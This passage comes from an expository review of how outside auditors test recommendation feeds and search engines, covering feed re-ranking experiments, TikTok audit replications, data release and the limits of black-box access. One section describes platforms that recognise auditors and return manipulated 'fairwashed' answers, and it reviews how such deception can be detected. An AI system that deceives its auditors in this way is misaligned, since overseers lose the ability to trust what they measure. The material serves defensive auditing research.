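| Warmth, asked within the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

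The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The effects on warmth after the experiment are small and only just distinguishable from zero, but two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Most participants (74%) said the extension had no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

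Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison makes the effect sound more lasting than the evidence supports, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then.

The experiment shows that the position of hostile posts affects people, but not that X's ranking promotes such posts, because the control group saw X's usual feed rather than a neutral one. In an exploratory analysis, hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. The sample also excluded people who identified with neither party and anyone whose feed was less than 5% political.

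*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. One moved up compassionate or well-reasoned posts, another also moved down insulting ones, and a third added news from credible outlets. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or that both sides were likely to value.

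Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers' overall index of hostility between parties fell by a tiny 0.03 standard deviations. People spent 0.32 minutes more a day on X, 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, and had slightly fewer positive experiences. The researchers detected no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

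Six months of a gentler feed changed people's feelings no more than one week did in the shorter study, though a cumulative effect should have produced a larger change. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because they altered the feeds in different ways and measured slightly different feelings. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if platforms adopted such rankings themselves, since that would also reach phones and change what people post.

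Keeping people in a long experiment is difficult. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 55% kept it for a week and completed at least one survey, and the last survey got only 3,739 responses. The people who dropped out didn't differ significantly from the final sample, so their leaving probably didn't create the effect. But 62% of the sample leaned Democratic, and everyone used the platforms on a computer.

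An auditor can ask participants to change a setting instead of altering software. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on For You shifted opinions in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after people went back to the chronological feed. Stray and colleagues note that the experiment found no effect on hostility between parties. The experiment is better evidence about X itself than a re-ranking study because it compares two feeds that X offers. But the setting changes the whole feed at once, so the comparison can't show which posts caused the shift.

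### Reports of bad experiences

The easiest way to involve users is to let them report what bothers them. For its RegretsReporter project, the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to install an extension and flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. Its 2021 report drew on 3,362 flagged videos, 71% of which YouTube had recommended.

Recommended videos made up 71% of the reports, but this doesn't by itself show that they are worse than videos people search for. If recommendations also accounted for 71% of what the volunteers watched, the reports would split the same way even if both kinds of video were equally bad. The auditor also needs to know how much the volunteers watched from each source, which an extension can count.

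Even with that count, researchers can't tell from the reports how common bad videos are. Suppose volunteers watch 100,000 videos and flag 100. They may have flagged a tenth of 1,000 bad videos, or half of 200. The reporting rate may also vary with the subject. Someone who comes to believe a conspiracy video is unlikely to regret watching it, so the reports may miss the people it affected most. Volunteers who join a project about regrettable videos also probably differ from other viewers.

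User reports are more useful as leads. If several people flag the same kind of video after watching something harmless, an auditor can use synthetic accounts to test whether that path is common. The privacy risk is lower than with continuous logging because each person decides what to send, but a report that includes the videos leading up to the flagged one can still reveal a lot about the person who sent it.

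### Users as auditors

Users can also help decide what counts as a problem. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops held in Glasgow in November and December 2025. The researchers chose 21 people from 32 applicants, aiming for a mix of ages and backgrounds, and paid each £40 for two and a half hours. They recruited on a university campus, so most participants were students or researchers, and only two were over 44.

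Participants tried two ranking programs on a copy of Wikipedia: BM25, which matches keywords, and MonoT5, a neural network that takes account of meaning. For the query "famous doctor", BM25 placed few relevant pages near the top, while MonoT5 returned mostly biographies. On a standard measure of relevance, where 1 means the most relevant pages all come first, BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1.

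Participants noticed at once that most of the doctors were European men, a problem the perfect score did not reflect. They also wanted to know which pages the system could draw on and how it measured fame. When the researchers added filters and a button that evened out representation, one participant compared the changes to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Others worried about political polarisation, the power of a few companies, and having no way to contest a ranking.

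Rezk and colleagues argue that ordinary metrics miss such harms. That is true of relevance scores, but a program could easily count the women in a list of doctors once someone decided that it mattered. Users are most valuable earlier, when the auditor is choosing what to measure. Users' theories about what causes polarisation are hypotheses, and a workshop can't test them.

In the last task, participants searched for "Tylenol", an American brand of painkiller, and saw MonoT5's top five results. The researchers had moved one of these, a biography of Helen Keaney, up from 17th place by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to it. Although the session was explicitly about auditing, participants accepted the results at first and became suspicious only after the facilitators had repeatedly asked them to look more closely.

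The researchers think MonoT5's earlier success had made people less critical. Participants' comments support this, and one participant said they had expected AI to be "wiser". But the researchers never manipulated BM25's results, so they can't show that trust in the better ranker was the cause. The biography may also have looked plausible because its snippet listed brands Keaney had advertised, including Tylenol. People in Glasgow may not know that brand well enough to judge what belongs in the results.

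The failure is still a good reason not to rely on users to spot tampering, particularly when a system usually works well. But auditors can ask users what worries them, and some of their hunches can be tested directly. In *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 15 people used software that generates matched personas to test their own theories about targeted adverts.

A future workshop could measure how well users detect manipulation by planting an example in half of each ranker's result lists and showing the lists in random order. Participants should mark suspicious results on their own before discussing them, so that one person doesn't alert the others. If they missed more of the manipulations in MonoT5's lists, that would be much better evidence that they trusted it too much.

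## Sharing tools and repeating an audit

Auditors often write software for a single audit, and much of it soon stops working. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools. One journalist said programs for collecting web data almost always have to be custom-built and "break all the time". Shared tools reduce this work and make it more likely that someone else can repeat the audit.

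### Tools for each job

Automation software types queries, scrolls through feeds and saves pages. Selenium does this for websites and Appium for phone apps. Both are free, and software companies use them to test their own products, so their upkeep doesn't depend on audit funding.

A parser turns a saved results page into data, such as each link's address, title and position. SerpAPI, the paid search service that Grossman and colleagues used, returns results already in this form. The auditor has no parser to maintain, but can't control exactly how the service runs the search. Parsers can also fail without an error message. If Google changes how it displays AI overviews, an old parser may miss them, making it look as if they have disappeared. An auditor who has kept the original pages can correct the parser and run it on them again.

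Account software creates logins and keeps each account's cookies from one session to the next. The code that Mosnar and colleagues published with *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* does this for TikTok's website. The researchers had to adapt it several times and last collected data with it in February 2025, so a new user will probably need to repair it.

For data donation, Ojewale and colleagues point to Mozilla's YouTube project and Citizen Browser, which the news organisation The Markup built from scratch. In 2022, Mozilla also listed Rally, which let people donate data for research on subjects such as Facebook's tracking network. All three served particular projects, so they are more useful today as models than as software to install.

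Auditors have less help with labelling. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed for cleaning and organising audit data, although a government auditor told them that working out what the data meant was 90% of the work. Meerkat, an open-source library in Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge Finalists*, is a partial exception. It helps auditors work with images, video and long texts, and its developers wanted non-programmers to be able to take part.

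Some workbenches are made entirely for such people. According to Rezk and colleagues, WeAudit guides users through documenting harms they notice in AI image generators, and produces reports for the systems' developers. PHAWM, a project based in Glasgow, provides workbenches for auditing both predictive and generative AI. Neither is specifically for search engines. Rezk and colleagues built a search page for their own workshops with PyTerrier, an open-source toolkit for running ranking programs on a chosen set of documents. Participants can use the page to compare rankers under controlled conditions, but not to find out how Google ranks pages.

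Before adopting any tool, an auditor should check when its developers last updated it and whether they answer bug reports. The auditor should then run it on a few live pages and compare its output with a record made by hand.

### Where tools are missing

The published version of the survey by Ojewale and colleagues, from 2025, covers 435 tools. The 2024 version breaks down 390 tools by the stage of an audit they serve:

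| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data | 42 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Access provided by the system's operator | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

Some tools serve more than one stage. Another table in the same paper gives slightly higher counts for most stages, but the stages rank in the same order.

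Many tools exist for standards, but 75 of them are statements of principle, 41 are checklists or similar self-assessments, and only 8% include any code or data. An external auditor of a feed will mostly need the 42 tools for collecting data, about three-quarters of which are open source. By contrast, companies built three-quarters of the tools that give auditors inside access, and only a quarter of those are open source.

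Both tools for communicating results display datasets. The researchers found no registry of audit reports, so anyone who wants to repeat an audit has no central place to look for earlier audits, their data or their corrections.

The researchers collected their examples between August 2022 and September 2023, so some of those tools may no longer work. They searched mainly in English and probably missed tools in other languages. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop paper that draws on the same interviews, argues that evaluation tools themselves often rely on methods designed for a single language.

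### Repeating the TikTok audits

Mosnar and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia tried to repeat two audits of TikTok's For You feed. One was the 2021 audit by Boeker and Urman, and the other was an audit that Vombatkere and colleagues published in 2024. The replication took about nine person-months of work over five months.

Much of the difficulty came from the earlier research. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked a description of its database, which the Slovak team had to reconstruct. The link to the other team's code did not work. The papers left out details such as how long accounts should watch a video, and sometimes contradicted the code. The original methods also had flaws. In some tests, accounts watched videos on their supposed interests for less time than they watched other videos, which may have given TikTok the opposite of the intended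 signal.

TikTok had also changed. About one in four items was now an advert and one in 20 a livestream, and the old scripts couldn't handle either. The code behind TikTok's pages differed between countries and changed several times during the study. One of the original audits had accounts look for videos about a sports event. Hardly anyone would still be posting about it, so the team chose new interests for the accounts.

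TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 after it. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. They suspect the bans were caused by the proxy servers meant to place each account in a particular country, because some of the servers were in a different country.

The researchers ran 17 scenarios between January and February 2025. In each scenario, a control account and a test account scrolled through 250 videos per session for four sessions, about a day apart. The test account differed in one respect, such as its country, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked them. The researchers ran four of the scenarios twice and got similar results.

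Boeker and Urman found that following a creator affected the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues concluded that watching a video for longer now had the strongest effect. The earlier audits had found little extra effect from watching more than 75% of a video. In the replication, watching a video twice had only slightly more effect than watching it once, but watching it four times had a strong effect.

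These conclusions depended heavily on the measure. One measure was the popularity of the recommended videos, which should fall as a feed becomes more specialised. The researchers compared the last 125 videos with the first 125:

| What the test account did | Change in popularity, control | Change in popularity, test account |
|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | −18% | −67% |
| Watched random videos for longer | −38% | −2% |
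| Liked by topic or creator | −66% | −64% |
| Watched videos on chosen topics for longer | −64% | −70% |

On this measure, random likes and follows had a large effect, while longer viewing of random videos appeared to make the feed less specialised. On the other measure, whether videos had hashtags in common, only longer viewing made the test account's feed less like the control's. The similarity fell by just 2.1% when the videos were random and 1.4% when they were on chosen topics.

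The choice of measure also affected the results for location. When the researchers compared the videos' hashtags using the Jaccard coefficient, control accounts in the US scored between 25% and 38% against each other. Scores involving accounts in other countries were mostly about a tenth of that. The researchers then counted two videos as fully similar if they shared even one hashtag, or if one hashtag contained another, as "cutecat" contains "cat". With this measure, the US accounts scored 80% to 90% against each other, and scores involving other countries were mostly about 65%. An auditor could therefore argue either that TikTok's feeds differ greatly between countries or that they are broadly alike, depending on the measure used.

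The evidence that watching is now the strongest signal is weak. The differences in hashtags are small, and most scenarios had only one pair of accounts. The comparison may also have understated the effect of likes and follows, because TikTok may not have counted many of them. TikTok's records of the accounts contained almost the full viewing history but lacked most of the likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary people's accounts if they used only the website, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected.

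One earlier result did hold up. About 36% of recommended videos matched the accounts' interests, within the 30% to 50% range that Vombatkere and colleagues had found. But the list of interests included hashtags as common as "love" and "fun", so videos in an unpersonalised feed might also have matched fairly often.

### What has changed since the last audit

If a repeated audit gets a different result, the cause could be a change in the recommender, the videos available to it, or the audit's method. The method is the easiest to check, because the auditor can run the old and new versions together. Suppose an audit in March finds that self-harm videos make up 6% of the feeds of accounts that linger on sad videos. By September the auditor has rewritten the script, and the figure is 10%. If the old script, repaired just enough to run, gives 7% in September, then three of the four extra points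 come from the rewrite. Similarly, an auditor who introduces a new measure needs to apply it to the March data as well.

Control accounts help to separate a change in content from a change in the recommender. Suppose the method stays the same, and the results are:

| | Accounts that linger | Accounts that scroll past |
|---|---|---|
| March | 6% | 1% |
| September, case A | 12% | 2% |
| September, case B | 12% | 1% |

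In case A, both figures have doubled, as would happen if people had posted twice as many self-harm videos and the recommender hadn't changed. But the gap between the groups has also grown from five points to ten, so an auditor who reported only the gap might wrongly say that TikTok had become more responsive to lingering. In case B, only the accounts that linger see more of these videos, so a change in the recommender is a more likely explanation.

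To be more certain, the auditor should measure the supply of videos separately, for instance by counting new posts for the same list of search terms in each round. The list needs updating as people's vocabulary changes, and when it changes, the auditor should use both the old and new lists for one round.

Frequent measurements also help auditors tell a change in the recommender from a change in content. A sudden shift across many unrelated topics suggests that the recommender changed, whereas a rise in one topic after a news event suggests new content. Mosnar and colleagues couldn't make this distinction with only two measurements more than three years apart. They also lacked the list of videos that one of the earlier audits had encountered, and they say the distinction is impossible without it.

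Even with frequent measurements, auditors can't always tell why a recommender's output changed. The system learns from its users, so its output can change because other people have started to behave differently, even if no engineer has altered the program.

### What to release

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a study of the auditing field, recommends that auditors disclose the key components of their findings for peer review. Only 7% of the 152 practitioners in its survey used a standard framework for their whole audit, according to Ojewale and colleagues, so a reader can't assume that two audits followed the same steps. The problems in the TikTok replication suggest what to publish:

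| Release | Why the next auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| All the code, with the database layout and software versions, in a permanent archive | To run the audit without guessing at missing parts |
| Each account's exact behaviour, including watch times, topics and breaks | To send the platform the same signals |
| Whether accounts used the website or the app, and their confirmed location | To avoid blaming the recommender for a faulty set-up |
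| Every item shown, with its position, time and description | To redo the calculations or try another measure |
| Results from control accounts and identical pairs | To compare the noise floors |
| Labels, labelling instructions, and any model and prompt used | To check that a category still means the same thing |
| Banned accounts, and actions missing from the platform's records | To judge which tests worked |
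| The original plan and a log of changes | To see which choices came after the data |

Before publication, the auditor should ask a colleague who didn't work on the audit to run the package on a different computer. This check would have exposed the missing database description.

### Privacy and known tests

Auditors can publish nearly everything that a synthetic account did, but its feed still contains real people's posts. If auditors publish only the posts' identification numbers, people can still withdraw their posts by deleting them, but the next auditor may find much of the data gone. Keeping the full text is easier to justify for posts by public figures and news outlets.

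Removing names from real users' records doesn't guarantee anonymity, because someone who searches for their own street and employer may be easy to identify. Instead of publishing these records, the auditor can publish the code, totals for groups large enough to hide individuals, and an invented dataset in the same format for testing the code. Other researchers can apply to analyse the real records on a secure computer, if participants agreed to this when they joined.

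A platform can also use a published test to see what to fix. Suppose an auditor releases 50 health queries, and the share of AI overviews with a serious error falls from 20% to 5% the following year. The engine may have improved overall, or its engineers may have corrected only those 50 answers. To find out, the auditor needs to test a second, private set of 50 queries from the same source in both years. If errors in that set fall only from 20% to 18%, the improvement is mostly limited to the published queries.

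The auditor can deposit the secret set of queries with a university or another trusted body before the first round, to prove that nobody chose them afterwards. Once the set is no longer needed, the auditor publishes it and writes a new one. The names and internet addresses of active test accounts should also stay secret.

Code that helps accounts avoid bot detection is riskier to publish. Mosnar and colleagues note that platforms ban automated accounts partly to stop coordinated manipulation, and the people behind such campaigns can download an auditor's code. An auditor could publish the code that controls what accounts watch and record, and share the code that avoids detection only with researchers who ask for it. Repeating the audit would then take longer, but the published code would still contain most of what a critic would want to check.

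### Audits on a schedule

Mosnar and colleagues call for repeated audits across several platforms, with accounts that behave more like people. They argue that without such audits, regulators can't verify whether a platform has made a change they demanded.

Labour is likely to be a large part of the cost. If every round took nine person-months, a quarterly audit would need three people working full time. Later rounds should be cheaper, because nobody has to reconstruct missing code again. But TikTok's pages changed several times during one study, so someone has to be available all year to fix the code. Labelling also costs money in every round. Mosnar and colleagues avoided it by relying on hashtags, but this made their results very sensitive to the choice of measure. They think continuous audits will need automatic labelling.

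A less demanding plan is to run a small test every week and the full audit once a year, or sooner if the weekly test raises an alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, however, a weekly test would give about 2.6 false alarms a year (52 × 0.05) if nothing had changed. Requiring a significant result two weeks running would reduce this to roughly one every eight years, provided that errors are independent from week to week, but it would delay the detection of a real change by a week.

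The EU paid for part of the TikTok replication through its Horizon Europe research programme and Slovakia's share of its pandemic recovery fund. Grants like these usually last a few years, and an audit that stops when its grant ends can't show whether a platform kept a promise. The auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed also named lack of funding as a barrier to getting results acted on. If platforms paid, auditors would depend on the companies they were testing. A regulator has a stronger reason to fund the routine work because it needs the measurements to check compliance.

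Several organisations could also share the cost. An auditor at a start-up told Ojewale and colleagues that the ideal would be an independent public archive of platform data for different groups to use. One team would then maintain the accounts and parsers, while journalists, academics and campaigners analysed the same records. But a mistake in the collection would affect all their findings, so at least one other team should collect a small sample separately.

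## What cannot be established without the platform's cooperation

An auditor can get the same test result every quarter and still not know how many real users have the same experience as the test accounts. The company has other facts that outsiders lack, such as what its software removed before ranking, which version of the service each user got, which signal caused a result, and what its staff knew.

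### From test accounts to the population

Suppose the self-harm audit uses three kinds of synthetic account, and a newspaper wants to know how common self-harm videos are in the average 18-year-old's feed. The answer depends on how many 18-year-olds behave like each kind of account, which the auditor doesn't know. Here are two possibilities:

| Behaviour | Self-harm videos in the feed | Share of users, case A | Share of users, case B |
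|---|---|---|---|
| Linger on every sad video | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Linger on half of them | 2% | 9.5% | 25% |
| Scroll past them | 0.1% | 90% | 70% |

The average is the sum of each group's rate multiplied by its share of users. It is 0.33% in case A and 1.07% in case B, although the audit found the same thing in both. Without information about users, the auditor can conclude only that the average is between 0.1% and 10%. The worst-affected group differs even more in size, with 5,000 out of a million users in case A and 50,000 in case B.

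These averages weight every user equally. If the people who linger on every sad video watch three times as many videos as everyone else, self-harm videos make up 0.43% of all videos shown in case A.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to explain how test accounts and real users can have different experiences. Following every recommendation led to niche content, but simulated users who could choose rarely picked it, and the recommender could then learn to show it less. The simulation doesn't show that this happens on any particular platform.

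Records from a panel of real users can narrow the range, but a representative panel of 1,000 would include only about five of the worst-affected users in case A. It is also hard to tell whether a panel is representative, because only the platforms have full information about who their users are, as AlgorithmWatch pointed out in *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022).

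With Facebook's data, researchers can directly calculate how much of what users see comes from sources that share their politics. *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes research done in partnership with Facebook's owner, Meta. In late 2020, about 231 million American adults used Facebook each month. About half of the content they saw came from sources that shared their politics, and less than 15% from sources with opposing views.

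### Posts that never reach the ranking

Suppose a trade union claims that X buries posts about a strike, and an auditor's test accounts never see those posts in For You. The ranking may have placed them too low, a filter may have removed them, or the software may never have selected them for ranking. If the posts are still on their authors' pages, the auditor can rule out deletion but can't tell which of these explanations is correct.

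X published a large part of its recommendation code in 2023 and again in 2025. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the code assembles the For You feed. The code gathers about 1,700 posts and filters them before and after scoring them. One filter drops posts more than 48 hours old. If X has switched them on, four others remove posts that its language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

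The published code doesn't define these labels, so an auditor who has read it still can't tell whether Grok would treat a strike announcement as spam. To prove that X filtered the posts out, the auditor would need X's record of which posts it considered and which filter rejected each one.

### Which version, and which signal

In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* ran hundreds of automated accounts on TikTok and found that the feed quickly filled with whatever they lingered on. That December, Finnish researchers repeated the experiment and didn't find this "rabbit hole" effect, according to AlgorithmWatch. TikTok may have changed its feed in between, the two sets of accounts may have been in different A/B tests, or the difference may have come from the researchers' methods. Without a record of which version each account received, nobody can tell which explanation is right. A general claim about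 TikTok's feed in 2021 may therefore be true of only some of its users.

Auditors can't tell from X's published code how much each predicted action, such as a like or a reply, adds to a post's score. The code includes 30 weights that determine this, but all of them are set to zero by default. X sets the real values separately, and they can differ between groups of users.

Causes are just as difficult to establish. To test whether paying for X's blue checkmark makes posts reach more people, an auditor could post the same material from matched accounts and buy subscriptions for half of them. A difference in reach would show that subscribing has an effect, but not whether the effect comes from the checkmark's role in ranking or from something else that changes with the subscription.

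Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code multiplied verified authors' scores by four for users who followed them and by two for those who didn't. The 2025 version no longer applies these boosts. The ranking model still receives the author's verification status, but X hasn't released the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the status raises a post's score, lowers it or makes almost no difference.

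X could determine whether verification status affects how its recommender scores posts by scoring the same posts with the status switched on and off. Morosini and colleagues explain that outsiders can't do this because they can't rerun the recommender on the same history with one input changed.

### What TikTok withheld from a tenth of its US users

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok document about an experiment the company began in 2021 (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*). According to the report, TikTok withheld a new safety feature from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to see whether the feature reduced time spent on the app.

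The feature was meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022 was one of the users who didn't get it. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that he viewed more than 7,500 videos in the two weeks before his death. TikTok's review found that 73% of them had themes of sadness or personal struggle, and that 10% broke the platform's rules on normalising suicide or self-harm. The review concluded that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

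The document is strong evidence that TikTok withheld the feature, but it can't show what would have happened if the boy had received it. In a court filing, TikTok confirmed that some users keep "the original experience" during tests, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *TikTok's safety experiment* that two US senators sent the company 13 questions about the experiment.

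An outside audit would probably have missed the experiment. Among 20 US test accounts, about two would have been in the group without the feature, and there is a 12% chance that none would have been. Suppose self-harm videos made up 3% of the feed with the feature and 6% without it. Two accounts at 6% would raise the audit's average only to 3.3%, and their results would look like ordinary variation. A much larger audit might have found two distinct groups, but it would not have shown why they differed. TikTok might also have left new accounts out of the experiment.

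According to allegations that a judge unsealed in October 2026, TikTok ran a second set of tests in which it gave thousands of users a version of its "Algo Refresh" tool that did nothing. The working version resets a user's recommendations. An auditor who pressed the button and saw no change might have blamed their own script, since platforms don't always register what test accounts do.

Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, reports that a product manager objected in an internal chat: "A placebo group completely conflicts with that." TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. If the message is authentic, it is evidence of what staff knew, which no test of the feed could provide. An outside auditor can at most send the company their findings and keep a dated copy, to show what the company knew from then on.

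### When a platform recognises the auditor

Meßmer and Degeling warn that some recommenders may be able to detect synthetic accounts and treat them differently. If so, auditors who use such accounts could accurately record a feed that no real user gets.

Theoretical work on this problem mostly deals with a simpler case, in which the platform sets up a special interface for auditors' questions. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that shows the auditor a fair model and later switches to an unfair one. Because the auditor can repeat the same questions after the audit, the new model has to give the same answers to them, but it can answer everything else differently.

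*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who has only the special interface can't detect answers manipulated to satisfy the fairness rule. The proof assumes that the platform knows the questions and the rule. If its real system fails the rule, the platform can look for a set of answers that would pass and send those instead. Asking more questions doesn't help, because a fair system could have given the same answers.

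The platform may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 job applications to a hiring program, 50 of them from women, and allows a gap of up to five percentage points between the two acceptance rates. The program accepts 45% of the men but only 20% of the women (ten). If the platform changes ten of the women's rejections to acceptances, which is 1% of all its answers, their rate rises to 40% and the program passes. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that the number of changes needed depends on the size of the smaller group, so unbalanced tests are easier to cheat on.

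To detect whether a platform is altering its answers, an auditor needs information that the platform doesn't control. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor starts with an expectation of what honest answers would look like. An auditor can also include questions whose true answers are already known to them. If the platform alters 10% of its answers at random and can't tell which 30 questions are checks, the chance that it alters the answer to at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

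Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare the special interface with what ordinary users see. Their method can work even if the two sources don't match perfectly. In a simulation where the auditor guessed people's gender from their first names with 94.2% accuracy, 127 comparisons were enough to detect the manipulation 70% of the time. But the auditor must know how many mismatches to expect from an honest platform, and must not get that figure from the platform. A platform that supplied the figure could claim that mismatches are common and hide its manipulation among them.

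An auditor with synthetic accounts can use real users' records as the second source. Suppose self-harm videos make up 6% of the feed for volunteers who linger on sad videos, but only 1% for test accounts that do the same. The platform may have recognised the test accounts, or it may know less about new accounts. Software faults can cause discrepancies between a platform's data service for researchers and its website, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues go too far when they say that any such discrepancy would signal intentional manipulation.

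The comparison also depends on the auditor's honesty. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) deals with auditors who secretly work with the platform. Its method has several auditors report over many rounds, so the honest ones can check each new report against earlier ones.

### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box tests can prove that a failure exists but not that it's absent. If an auditor sends 1,000 random queries of one kind and finds no failures, the true failure rate for such queries is probably below 0.3%. But the result doesn't rule out rare failures on those queries, or failures of any frequency on other kinds. Auditors also can't test a filter separately from the rest of the system.

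Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to study a model's internal workings. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. From outside, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With internal access, the auditor can also check whether the model's representations reveal the user's politics. Finding that they don't would be stronger evidence against tailored answers than finding no pandering in the conversations.

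They also want auditors to see code, training data, deployment details and internal test results. The last two may be the most useful for recommendation feeds, since they could have revealed the TikTok experiment. Auditors could protect trade secrets by working on the company's premises or through a secure connection, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

The main case for black-box testing is that it examines the service people actually use. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call it the minimum for an informative audit. It works regardless of how the system is built and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. They also say the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the platform treats the auditor like any other user.

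Black-box access also protects independence, because the auditor needs no contract with the company. But companies have their own reasons to prefer it. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

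The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Cen and Alur accept that some questions may need stronger access. An auditor's independence matters more than access to the code for showing that a child's account can reach videos TikTok says it blocks. Black-box tests aren't enough to show that this never happens, or that a particular filter caused the failure.

Access to code has limits too. X's release contains about 615,000 lines, and Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on something missing from the release, such as a model, a list or a setting. They also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the feed no longer uses, which a less careful auditor could have mistaken for further gaps. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

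### Experiments run by the platforms

Companies can run experiments that outsiders cannot. In 2021, Twitter published a randomised experiment on several million users that tested whether its ranked timeline favoured some political parties. AlgorithmWatch reports that the timeline favoured right-wing parties' content in the United States, Canada, Japan, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, but not in Germany.

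Twitter assigned users to groups at random, which rules out the possibility that one group contained more right-wing users. But the comparison doesn't identify which part of the ranking was responsible, and it is weak evidence about X today. Twitter also chose what to test and whether to publish it. A result that embarrasses the company is easier to believe than one that flatters it, but outsiders can't tell what a company has left unpublished.

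Meta worked with academics on a series of experiments for the 2020 US election. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, two professors led the outside team and chose 15 other researchers. Meta said it had no power to restrict the findings, but it was closely involved in shaping the research questions and methods.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that gave some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggests that the ranking normally reduces such content.

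Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook's ranking wasn't in its normal state during the experiment. After the election, Meta had made temporary emergency changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues found that these changes reduced misinformation in the feed, and said the original paper hadn't accounted for them. *Science*, which had published the experiment, printed their letter with an editorial and a reply from the original researchers, according to Courthouse News.

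The random assignment is still valid despite the objection, so the difference between the two groups is good evidence about Facebook's ranking during the study. But readers can't assume that the ranking reduces misinformation at other times. To avoid such disputes, a company should give researchers a dated list of every change to the ranking during a study, and the researchers should publish it with the results.

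### Claims and the access they need

The table holds only if the work at each level is done carefully. Records from real users can also support the claims in the first group. Internal access helps only if it includes the relevant logs, settings or messages.

| Access | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| From outside | A child's account can reach material that the platform says it blocks | One well-documented case |
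| From outside | Lingering on sad videos increases the share of self-harm videos that test accounts get | Matched synthetic accounts and a noise floor |
| From outside | An AI overview contradicts a page it cites | Saved copies of the answer and the page |
| With users' data | Participants click on more partisan news than the search engine shows them | Records of both results and clicks |
| With users' data | Moving hostile posts down the feed makes participants less angry | An altering extension and a control group |
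| With users' data | About 5% of users get a feed with many self-harm videos | Records from a large, representative panel |
| Only with internal access | Exactly 48,210 people were shown a particular video | The platform's exposure logs |
| Only with internal access | A filter removed a post before ranking | A log of rejected posts and the reasons |
| Only with internal access | The ranking model gives verified authors higher scores | The model's scores with verification switched on and off |
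| Only with internal access | The company withheld a safety feature from a tenth of its users | Records of which users were in the test |
| Only with internal access | Staff knew about a harm before anyone outside told them | Dated internal messages or reports |

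## Legal risk and official routes to platform data

An auditor who runs synthetic accounts usually breaks the platform's terms of service, which tend to forbid false identities and automated data collection. The company can close the accounts, including the auditor's personal ones, or sue for breach of contract. It may also accuse the auditor of a computer crime, or of breaking privacy law by copying other people's posts. EU law gives some researchers an official way to get data, but the process is slow and provides only part of the data auditors need.

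### Terms of service and computer crime

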